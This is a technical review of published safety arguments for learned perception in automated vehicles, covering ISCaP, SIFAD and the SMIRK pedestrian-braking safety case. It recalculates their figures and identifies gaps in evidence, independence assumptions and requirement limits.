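ISCaP builds on the patterns of errors that Salay and colleagues define over a whole drive. It divides driving into snapshots called states, one per frame, and limits the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by misperception. For each dangerous scenario, this probability is the product of three factors:

crash rate given the misperceptions × misperception rate in the scenario × exposure to the scenario

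Exposure is the probability that a state completes such a scenario. The limit for the detector is the sum of the limits for all scenarios, plus a residual for everything the scenarios leave out. A developer can start with a target and divide it among the scenarios, or start with test results and add them up.

Salay and colleagues analyse a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car in town at 40 km/h. The moving car uses PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, at 10 frames per second. Braking gently, it needs about 35 metres and 55 frames to stop at a safe distance. From calculations and simulation, they conclude that a crash requires braking to be interrupted for about half a second, or 5 frames, at the worst moment. The tracker bridges nine consecutive misses before it loses the stopped car, so they set the minimum for a crash at 14 misses.

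They make two cautious choices. They count any 14 misses among the 55 frames, even scattered ones that the tracker could bridge, and they assume that every such approach ends in a crash, which gives a crash rate of 1.

The misperception rate comes from KITTI images with a car ahead. Scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres count as crowded.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
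| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 0.0011% | 0.0089% |

(The formula the paper prints for its metric counts the frames without a miss, but the figures in its tables are miss rates.)

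The contributions add up to about 0.01%, or one dangerous approach in 10,000. To estimate the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres. The automated car travels 1.11 metres per state, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or 0.0022. Multiplying the three factors gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of this limit, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in normal ones. They contribute so much because the sample of crowded scenes is small, which leaves a wide margin for error. With ISCaP, the developer can see that labelling more crowded scenes would lower the limit more than improving the detector in normal ones. Retraining the detector changes only the measured miss rates, so most of the argument can stay as it is.

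### Testing the stopped-car result

The limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ applies to a single state, which lasts a tenth of a second. The following calculations are not in the paper. An hour of driving contains 36,000 states, so the limit permits 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in about 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres from a single scenario. No vehicle-level criterion would accept that rate, although it is a cautious upper limit rather than a prediction, and Salay and colleagues present the example as a demonstration of the method.

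The limit for crowded scenes is also too low. Salay and colleagues calculate it with a normal approximation, which they consider suitable for more than 30 frames. The approximation is unreliable here because a 4.5% miss rate over 67 frames is only three misses. The upper end of an exact 99% interval is about 15.4% instead of 11.0%. With that limit, the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene rises from 0.2% to 3.6%, and the limit for the whole scenario becomes about 16 times as high, or one crash in 8 hours.

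The assumption that misses in different frames are independent has an even larger effect. If misses were fully correlated, as for a car the detector never recognises, a miss in one frame would mean a miss in all 55. The probability of a dangerous approach would then equal the miss rate per frame, about 7% at the upper limits. This is roughly 700 times the published figure and would mean a crash every 11 minutes.

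Full correlation for every car is unrealistic, but the limit would rise elevenfold if the detector never recognised one stopped car in 1,000, perhaps a trailer with an unusual load. The miss rate per frame would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for a test on 1,479 frames to reveal.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider it appropriate to treat errors in different frames as independent for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames. They propose separate formulas for typical and atypical cars. Whether an error persists also depends on its cause. Disturbances from rain may change from frame to frame, but a surface that reflects laser pulses poorly stays the same throughout the approach.

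The minimum of 14 misses also holds only if the tracker is already following the stopped car, because it includes nine misses that the tracker bridges. If the car comes into view only 35 metres away, for example when a lorry in between changes lanes, the tracker has no existing track with which to bridge misses. With the braking figures in the example, 12 consecutive misses at constant speed are then enough to make a crash unavoidable.

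The total also includes a residual term, but Salay and colleagues do not assign it a value. They suggest deriving it from a list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported US light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the residual if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers. This assumption is doubtful because automated cars may brake hard for objects that do not exist, which people rarely do. The gaps in KITTI's labels add a smaller doubt.

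### SIFAD starts from the scenario and simulates the rest

Werling and colleagues do not simply allocate an error rate to each component from the vehicle's criterion. They start with a provisional share of the permitted risk for each scenario, design the system, measure its errors, and then simulate whether the total stays within the limit. Their first estimate for a scenario uses four factors:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × probability of a dangerous reaction × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

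Some scenarios need no requirement for the detector. In one example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts, a 10% chance of severe injury each time gives 0.6 severe injuries in a billion hours, which is accepted as a tolerable risk.

A partly blocked lane is much more demanding. In a traffic jam, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to stop in time. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that a collision is certain without a reaction, and that 10% of collisions are fatal. With a limit of one death in a billion hours, the system may fail in only one of 2 million encounters, a rate too low to test directly by restaging the scene.

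Werling and colleagues therefore use a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and have the car brake when at least two of them report an obstacle. In an introductory example with pedestrians, the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of encounters gives estimated failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the errors are independent, at least two sensors fail in the same encounter about 11 times in a million. A direct test of the combined system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

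This estimate is an average, not an upper bound. With 95% upper bounds for the individual sensors, the combined figure would be about six times as high. The assumption that the sensors fail independently matters more. Werling and colleagues point out that LiDAR and radar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. If this made both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, the combined system would fail about ten times as often as estimated, and 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case.

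The paper reuses the same counts for the blocked lane but prints the three probabilities there ten times too low. With the correct values, two or more sensors would fail together in about 1 of 91,000 encounters, which misses the target of 1 in 2 million by a factor of 22. The printed values give about 1 in 9 million, which would meet the target. A reviewer should ask which values were used in the simulation that follows.

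In that simulation, Werling and colleagues model the distance at which a sensor detects the obstacle, not just whether it does, because a late detection may still reduce the speed of the collision. ISCaP's stopped-car example treats every dangerous approach as a crash. To find out what affects the detection distance, Werling and colleagues recommend varying several conditions together in track tests. In an example with artificial data, testing all 16 combinations revealed that the angle of the stopped car mattered, which changing one condition at a time had missed despite using slightly more runs.

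The model also represents causes that affect several parts of the system at once. Rain shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, the detector is late in 10% of encounters in rain and 1% in dry weather, and a late detection leads to a crash 50% of the time in rain and 5% of the time in dry weather. The crash rate per encounter is then 0.1 × 10% × 50% + 0.9 × 1% × 5%, or 0.55%. Averaging each rate over all weather before multiplying (1.9% × 9.5%) gives only 0.18%, because it ignores that both rates are higher in rain.

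For the blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, about seven times the limit of 0.15 for all scenarios together. High speed was the main cause. Werling and colleagues limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because they did not want to lower its top speed in general. In the example, this brings the risk within the limit without changing the detectors. Fränzle's talk abstract in *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?* similarly describes traditional safety mechanisms as a bridge between the performance of perception and the safety of the whole function.

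SIFAD is more realistic than ISCaP but much harder to check. A reviewer can recalculate ISCaP's stopped-car result from a single page of figures, whereas SIFAD requires confidence in many distributions and in the assumed links between them. BMW worked on SIFAD with partners including the Technical University of Munich, and used it to develop and release a car. But the published examples are less realistic for the sake of clarity, and Werling and colleagues give no accident or error rates to support their statement that the car performs as expected on the road.

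### Injecting perception errors into a simulation

Both methods require knowing how often a given error leads to a crash. Developers can find this out by giving a simulated car false information. A perception error model supplies it by replacing the sensors and the detector with a single module that takes the true positions of all objects and deletes, moves or delays some of them. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) explains that this avoids simulating the sensors in detail. It also avoids the question of whether the detector responds to rendered images as it would to real ones.

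In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Missed objects, blind regions, errors in direction, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Gradual errors in position brought the cars closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Counting only collisions would not have revealed this loss of safety margin.

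These results show which kinds of errors the car tolerates, but they do not give a crash rate for the road. Nascimento and colleagues chose not to tie the errors to a particular detector, so the simulation does not show how often a real detector would make them. It also covers only one type of junction, and it includes other vehicles but not pedestrians. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it calculates how the probability of an accident changes with assumed probabilities of failure in perception and in the driving policy.

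An error model used to estimate a crash rate has to reproduce the errors of the car's detector, including how long they last. Deleting 5% of detections at random would almost never produce the 16 consecutive misses in the earlier example. Nascimento and colleagues describe models that learn such sequences from recorded data. Some other models can only alter objects that exist in the simulation, so they never produce a phantom pedestrian that makes the car brake on an empty road. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a generative error model for testing driving software. A developer should check that an error model reproduces the observed lengths of runs of misses as well as the average miss rate.

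### Which links evidence could discharge

The stopped-car example has seven links between the detector and the risk of a crash.

| Link | Status | Reason, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Discharged under assumptions | A stopped car at every junction, junctions 500 metres apart |
| A crash requires at least 14 misses | Discharged under assumptions | The tracker is already following the stopped car |
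| Crash rate after 14 misses | Discharged | The value of 1 is the highest possible |
| Miss rate in normal scenes | Discharged under assumptions | Correct labels, and independent frames that represent the ODD |
| Miss rate in crowded scenes | Open | 67 frames do not support the limit of 11%, but about 150 with 7 misses would |
| Probability of 14 misses in one approach | Open | The calculation treats frames as independent |
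| Residual for other scenarios | Open | No value |

Fleet data could replace the assumptions about exposure, and more labelled frames could establish the miss rate in crowded scenes. To estimate the probability of 14 misses, the developer should test complete approaches instead of single frames. If none of 30,000 independent approaches contained 14 misses, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would hold without any assumption about how misses cluster. The test would take 375 hours of driving if there were a stopped car at every junction.

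Such a test would support the published figure of one crash in 126 hours, which is still far too high. To reduce it to one in 10 million hours, other parts of the car would have to prevent all but about one in 80,000 of these crashes. The residual risk is the hardest part of the argument to support because a developer can only estimate the risk of scenarios that somebody has thought of.

The same reasoning applies to the example argument for emergency braking, where goal G2 permits the detector to miss one pedestrian in a thousand. Krook and colleagues allow at most one incident in 100,000 to end in a collision at 20 to 30 km/h. If a miss in G2 means that the detector fails to find the person in time, at most one miss in 100 may lead to such a collision. A second sensor could provide this protection, but to show this with 95% confidence, it must find all of about 300 pedestrians whom the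 camera missed. As with a runtime monitor, collecting these misses on the road would take as many encounters as testing the whole system directly, here 300,000. Provoking misses on a test track, for example with dark clothing at dusk, is quicker, but the developer must then show that the second sensor works equally well for the misses that occur on the road.

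## A complete published case examined: SMIRK

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole safety argument for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. They also published the code, requirements and test results. They built SMIRK because researchers had no open driver-assistance system with a safety case to study. Such full publication is rare, and outsiders can read only parts of the safety arguments from KI Absicherung and BMW. Anyone can recalculate SMIRK's published results, and some of these calculations lead to different verdicts from the original ones.

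### How SMIRK decides to brake

The simulated car has a radar and one camera with a 45-degree view. SMIRK works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates when the car would hit it if both kept their speed and direction. If this is less than 4 seconds away, SMIRK examines the latest camera image.
2. YOLOv5s, a small detector with about 7.5 million weights, looks for a pedestrian.
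3. The "safety cage" checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data. It runs an autoencoder on the part of the image inside the detector's box and rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is too large.
4. Hand-written rules check plausibility, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The cage can only cancel braking, so it prevents "ghost braking" for objects that are not pedestrians but, unlike the monitors discussed earlier, cannot help when SMIRK misses a pedestrian. This follows from the hazard analysis. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can do almost nothing about sudden unnecessary braking. That reasoning suits a driver-assistance system but not a car without a driver.

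The cage is inactive within 10 metres, where the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish people from simple shapes. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the encounter.

The project kept the ODD tiny so that it could finish the case. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on rural single-lane roads through open fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

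### The six stages of AMLAS

The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with argument patterns, which are GSN templates that developers adapt to their own system. Each stage produces one argument:

- **Scoping:** The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it within the ODD. The pattern assumes that the vehicle-level hazard analysis produced the right requirements.
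- **Requirements:** The developer has translated these into valid requirements for the model, and the model satisfies them. SMIRK has one branch for missed pedestrians and another for ghost braking.
- **Data:** The data requirements are adequate, and the datasets meet them. The second claim splits into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
- **Learning:** The developer chose a suitable type of model and suitable settings, and the model passes the developer's internal tests.
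- **Verification:** The model also meets its requirements on data that played no part in development, in a test independent of the developers.
- **Deployment:** The requirements still hold once the model is part of the whole system, and continue to hold in operation.

AMLAS prescribes 34 documents as evidence for these arguments. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the method covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. SMIRK fits within both restrictions. Borg and colleagues used ISO 21448 for the hazards of the whole system and AMLAS for the model, and found that the two worked well together.

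### Requirements and data

SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Most of the numerical requirements for the detector come from Gauerhof and colleagues' crossing example, including the 50-centimetre limit on position errors. The requirement to find 93% of pedestrians comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach 93%, but this does not establish that 93% is safe enough.

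Scripts generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, 616 for each of eight human figures. The scenarios vary the figure's speed, direction and starting position. Another 100 scenarios show geometric shapes, which stand for everything that is not a pedestrian. The three datasets contain different figures and shapes:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
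| Internal tests | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This separation is much stricter than a random split, because the detector was not trained on any of the people in the verification set. But the set's 202,712 pedestrian images show only three different human figures, so they provide little evidence about how SMIRK would respond to others.

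SMIRK's data requirements improve on those in the crossing example, which often specified a "sufficient" range. SMIRK's data must cover the complete range of conditions in the ODD, and reviewers can check this because the ODD is so small.

### Results on the verification data

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
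| Misses at most 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. In the later tests of the whole system, the slowest detection took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. As shares of pedestrians, they would be 98.0% found and 3.4% missed with the cage, which does not change the verdicts.

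The last row does affect Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets every requirement. Their results table uses a limit of 3% for the five-frame sequences, but the requirement is success in 99% of sequences, so the limit should be 1%. By that limit, the detector alone has too many false detections and SMIRK with the cage has too many repeated misses, so neither version meets all the requirements as written.

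The false-detection rate also depends heavily on how many shapes the dataset contains. Subtracting the results for the three people from the totals leaves 1,000 images from the shape scenarios. The detector alone mistook a shape for a person in 456 of them, and the cage rejected all 456 false detections. Because shapes make up only 0.5% of the images, the detector's average over the whole dataset is 0.21 false detections per 100 images, compared with 45.6 per 100 on the shape images.

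### The cage rejects the construction worker

The cage also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians. The following miss rates, calculated from the published counts, cover all distances:

| Group | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the cage |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Businesswoman | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
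| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Borg and colleagues list the construction worker's results under "males", but he is the only adult man in the verification set. He accounts for 92% of the correct detections that the cage rejected, probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

All the rejections of real people happened within 50 metres. The published tables do not give the worker's miss rate for this range, but a reader can estimate it. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 2,927 images at this range. The child appears in 249 of them and the woman in at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. If he and the woman appear equally often within 50 metres, as they do in the full set, about 29,000 images show him there, and his miss rate is about 9%. This estimate exceeds the 7% limit, even though the average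 is 3.2%, and conflicts with the requirement to recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

If the cage rejected the worker in the first frame, SMIRK would never brake for him, because rejections are permanent. This matters most at lower speeds. Under the 4-second rule, a car travelling at 70 km/h first checks a stationary person from 78 metres away, a distance at which the cage rejected nobody. At 30 km/h, the first check happens at 33 metres.

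SMIRK's failures to detect the child matter less than the table suggests, because 93% of them occurred more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in only 0.9% of images. The detector has more difficulty with people who are partly outside the image, and Borg and colleagues record this weakness in the case. They call these people "occluded", but the ODD contains nothing that could hide a pedestrian from the camera, so the results provide no evidence about detecting a child behind a parked car.

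### Braking tests in the simulator

Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. Even if the repeated runs count as independent, 50 encounters without a failure only support an upper bound of about 6% on SMIRK's rate of failing to brake. Eight of these encounters involved the construction worker, so the upper bound for him is 31%, and his successful runs are compatible with a miss rate of 9%.

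The car hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios. Neither collision counts as a failure, because SMIRK only has to start braking. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second when it started to brake and at 15.99 when it hit her. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 12 metres per second. A reviewer should ask why the car hardly slowed down.

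The choice of scenarios also has gaps. The 25 scenarios are supposed to cover every pair of conditions, but they can't, because six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one scenario has someone moving straight towards the car, and it ended in the collision at almost full speed. Some recorded speeds also differ from the plan. In scenario 6, the car was supposed to travel at 15 to 20 metres per second, but its recorded starting speed was 3.73.

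### Rating the main goals

The statuses in this table apply only to the simulated ODD.

| Goal | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping: the component meets its safety requirements | The goals below | The hazard analysis produced the right requirements | Several goals below are open | Open |
| Requirements: the numerical limits are valid | Workshops and a formal inspection | Inspectors would notice a limit that is too loose | Nobody derived the 93% from a tolerable risk | Open |
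| Requirements: the cage rejects unfamiliar objects | It rejected every false detection of a shape | Only pedestrians and simple shapes appear | An animal on the road | Discharged under assumptions |
| Data: the datasets are sufficient | Code reviews and checks of distributions | Three figures are enough for training | The cage rejects the construction worker | Open |
| Learning: the model passes the internal tests | Internal results with the cage | People at the edge of the image need no separate limit | SMIRK missed 24% of them | Discharged under assumptions |
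| Verification: the test is independent | Engineers from another company led it | The project's account of who did what is correct | The project removed most records of each partner's work | Discharged under assumptions |
| Verification: the model meets its requirements on new data | Results on 208,884 images | Good averages are enough | Too many repeated misses, and a miss rate of about 9% for the worker | Open |
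| Deployment: SMIRK brakes correctly in the 38 scenarios | 76 simulated runs | The runs match the planned scenarios | Recorded speeds differ from the plan | Discharged under assumptions |
| Deployment: the requirements continue to hold in operation | The cage and the driver | The driver brakes when SMIRK does not | The cage cannot notice a missed pedestrian | Open |

The consultancy Semcon led the development of the detector with support from RISE, a Swedish research institute. The model test was independent because engineers from another company, Infotiv, led it. The braking tests lacked this independence, because the three people who decided that SMIRK had passed the main ones worked at RISE or Semcon.

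Existing methods could close several of the open goals. The project could add people in work clothes to the training data, correct the limit for repeated misses and test again with new figures. Justifying the limits themselves is harder because it requires linking detector errors to crash risk, which ISCaP and SIFAD are meant to do.

SMIRK is good evidence that developers can write a complete argument for a learned detector in a narrow simulated domain, and that outsiders can inspect it closely enough to find mistakes. It provides no evidence of safety on a road, since none of the tests used a real camera, radar or pedestrian. AI Sweden hosts the images, and its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* goes too far when it calls the argument and its 34 documents "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals".

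### What the project cost and what its members learned

Borg and colleagues do not report working hours, but the case took a lot of effort. The project lasted two years, built on a collaboration that began in 2016, and involved authors from six organisations. The journal version of the paper is 69 pages long. For the formal inspections, reviewers read the specifications separately and then compared their findings. The overlap helped the project team estimate how much work remained. A similar method can estimate how many pedestrians two independent annotation teams both missed.

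Several of the lessons concern choices that a short summary of a safety case would probably leave out:

- **Negative examples:** Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless a script puts it there. The detector learned to distinguish people from shapes only after the developers added images of cylinders, and how to specify such examples for synthetic data remains an open question.
- **Evaluation:** Newcomers found the overlap rule for false detections confusing, so the project recommends training everyone involved in how the metrics work.
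- **Model selection:** The score used to choose between trained models contains safety trade-offs. The project used average precision at an overlap of 0.5 because it was easier to interpret than YOLOv5's default mix of scores.
- **Input to the cage:** An autoencoder that received the whole image could notice nightfall or heavy fog, but not a small shape on the road. Stretching the contents of the detector's box to the proportions of an average pedestrian worked best.

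A more surprising obstacle was that companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them liable for SMIRK. The project therefore removed most of the information about which partner had done what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work. This reluctance may help explain why carmakers publish so few complete cases.

They acknowledge other limits too. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes have a single, simpler one, so better radar models might change the results. They did not study how SMIRK would work alongside other assistance systems, and they wrote it in Python, which they consider a poor choice for safety-critical software. In the code repository, RISE states that the project assumed compliance with ISO 26262 and did not assure external tools. RISE also forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles.

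The data is less open than the code. In *SMIRK*, a companion paper on the software, Socha, Borg and Henriksson describe the training data as publicly available, but AI Sweden offers it only to its partners. Other reviewers can regenerate the images with the published scripts if they have the simulator.

### Later work with SMIRK

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg extended the images with MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 sequences in which groups of up to three pedestrians cross from one or both sides. They used it in work on recognising types of crossing. The original safety case does not cover these scenes, because its ODD allows only one pedestrian. Including them would require revising the requirements and repeating most of the tests.

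*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which concerns driving models that combine vision, language and action, cites both SMIRK papers. People who write safety arguments therefore still refer to SMIRK, even though much larger models have appeared since.

The follow-up project, SMILE IV, moves from cars to small autonomous vehicles. It runs from September 2023 to November 2026 with 7.23 million Swedish kronor in public funding, according to Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*. Halmstad University's *SMILE IV* describes two uses, transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. These robots will often be within 10 metres of people, where SMIRK's cage is switched off, so the project will need a different way to reject unfamiliar objects at close range.

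## Reviewing the whole argument and keeping it valid after release

A reader of SMIRK's case can recalculate individual results from the published counts. Judging how well the results together support the case is harder, because sound pieces of evidence can still make a weak argument when they share a flaw or don't address the claim they are meant to support.

### What goes wrong when strands are combined

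A second piece of evidence adds much only if it could mislead independently of the first. Suppose a detector misses too many pedestrians, but a test report has a 10% chance of looking good anyway, and so does a second test that adds artificial rain to the images. If the two results are independent, both will look good only 1% of the time.

But both tests use the same annotated images. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the annotators overlooked the same people the detector misses, and that this accounts for most of the 10% chance that a bad detector passes each test. A bad detector would then pass both tests about 8% of the time. Suppose also that a good detector would always pass both. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the detector is good should end up 99% confident if the tests are independent, but only 93% confident if they share this flaw. The first test alone would justify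 91% confidence, so the second adds very little.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) that evidence is often not independent in practice, for instance when several metrics rely on one dataset or model. A simple precaution is to list the images, annotators and software behind each item of evidence and look for overlaps.

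Another common mistake is to offer process evidence for a performance claim. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, distinguish a product argument, about the finished system, from a process argument, about how people developed and assessed it. They want both in a case for an automated vehicle, but one cannot replace the other. For example, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* suggests requiring a set number of independent experts to approve the reasons for a model's design. Their approval supports the claim that the developers chose the design carefully, but not the claim that the network misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand, because experts can approve a network that misses one in fifty.

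Adler and Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE, writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, describe a structure that makes this mistake easier to spot. One line of argument shows that the developers reduced the risk as far as practicable. A second, independent line gives quantitative evidence that the reduction is enough, and a reviewer will notice if that evidence is missing.

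Assumptions cause trouble when nobody is responsible for checking them. The detector's developers may assume that the camera team will keep the lens clean, while the camera team assumes that the vehicle's owner will refill the washer fluid. If a case rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

Herd and colleagues keep assumptions visible by treating a goal with an assumption as a conditional claim, such as "G2, given that the annotations are correct", and passing the condition up to every goal that depends on that claim. The top goal then has a full list of conditions. Each condition still needs a named person responsible for checking it. Adler and Kläs suggest that software in the car can monitor some of them during operation.

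### Three ways to express confidence

In a qualitative review, experts judge each step of the argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a structured version based on assurance claim points, which the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 also includes. At each point, the argument's author gives grounds for the step, lists the remaining doubts and argues that they are too small to matter. Burton, Habli and Hawkins (2019) apply a similar idea to pedestrian recognition and give criteria for judging how much a piece of performance evidence contributes to the case.

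This approach suits questions that nobody can answer by counting, such as whether the definition of a pedestrian fits the streets in the ODD. The objection is that the verdict depends on who reviews the case. The approach also gives no figure for the risk that the top claim is false.

Assurance 2.0 gives reviewers more points to challenge. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain that it allows only five kinds of step: making a claim more concrete, substituting an equivalent or more useful claim, splitting a claim into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Each step is justified by a "side claim". For example, arguing from "few misses on the test images" to "few misses on the road" requires a side claim that the images are representative of the road, which a reviewer can challenge directly with a defeater.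 The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for supporting evidence. The objection applies here too, because the people who write a case often choose which defeaters to record and may prefer those they can answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and how to handle defeaters in practice among the method's unsolved problems.

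Counting the defeaters doesn't solve the problem either. Herd and Burton (2024) point out in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that eliminating three of five defeaters does not mean 60% confidence. One of the remaining two might be that annotators missed everyone in the shade. Paying someone outside the project to find defeaters, and giving them the data to run their own tests, would help more.

### Confidence as a number

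Herd and Burton use subjective logic, which represents an opinion about a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). More data reduces uncertainty, whether the new results are successes or failures.

Their example is a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction-site signs, a recall of 98%. This gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004, with a 95% interval for the recall from 95.6% to 99.1%. They then discount the opinion to reflect how well the network's confidence scores are calibrated, which widens the interval to 94% to 99.4%. They recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. If the dataset covers only 90% of the listed combinations of conditions, the lower end of the interval drops to 70%.

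Subjective logic has the advantage of separating bad results from missing knowledge. A detector that failed half its tests and one that nobody has tested both look like "50%" on an ordinary scale. Subjective logic assigns high disbelief to the first and high uncertainty to the second.

Critics usually object that such numbers are spurious, and the sign example partly supports them. The calibration was good, with a belief of 0.995, yet discounting raised the uncertainty from 0.004 to 0.01, which is equivalent to cutting the sample from 480 signs to about 200. Herd and Burton reason that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but the ten recorded misses already include those. They acknowledge that further work must check how well the results capture the actual statistical uncertainty, so for now the 94% figure is cautious but has no clear statistical meaning.

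The result also depends on values that people choose. In a small GSN example by Herd and colleagues, every item of evidence is completely certain, but the belief in the top goal is only 0.86 because they assigned each inference a belief of 0.95 to illustrate the method. One of the goals has no evidence, but a reader cannot tell this from the 0.86 because another goal supports the same claim.

Subjective logic has separate rules for independent and dependent evidence. If two reports cover the same 480 signs, "cumulative fusion" counts them as 960 and halves the uncertainty, while "averaging fusion" leaves it unchanged. Neither rule quite fits two tests that only partly overlap, like the pair with shared annotations. Herd and colleagues say that treating such dependence systematically is an important next step.

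These numbers are most useful for comparing versions of one argument, for example to see which missing evidence would most reduce uncertainty. They are a poor basis for a release threshold. Even *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, which comes from Fraunhofer IKS like much of the work on subjective logic, acknowledges that quantitative methods depend on subjective judgement. It recommends combining qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence. For a learned detector, explicit defeaters seem the best starting point, because most serious doubts are specific enough to test.

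### Independent assessment and published safety cases

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case and calls for an assessor independent of the developers. Loba and colleagues explain that the standard contains criteria for judging whether a case is acceptable, but no process for constructing one. Under the standard, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data.

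The standard doesn't set a permitted miss rate, so the assessor has to examine the developer's justification for one. For a detector, the GSN drawing and a summary of the results aren't enough to do this. SMIRK's average miss rate within 50 metres met its limit, and only the detailed counts showed that the safety cage kept rejecting the construction worker. An assessor should be able to see the counts for each group and run the detector on images the developer has never had.

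Loba and colleagues, who include engineers from the truck maker MAN and the inspection company TÜV SÜD, recommend adding two branches to the argument to help outside reviewers. One explains the system and the developer's terminology. The other, the "soundness argument", describes how the developer looked for weaknesses in the case, for instance through independent reviews and defeaters.

The public sees much less. Loba and colleagues find that manufacturers' safety reports often leave their argument implicit. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published a structure similar to GSN, but without evidence for its claims. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published the general method behind its safety case and statistics on its vehicles' crashes, but not the completed argument. Outsiders therefore can't check how often either company's perception system misses a pedestrian,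 or what data the company used to measure this.

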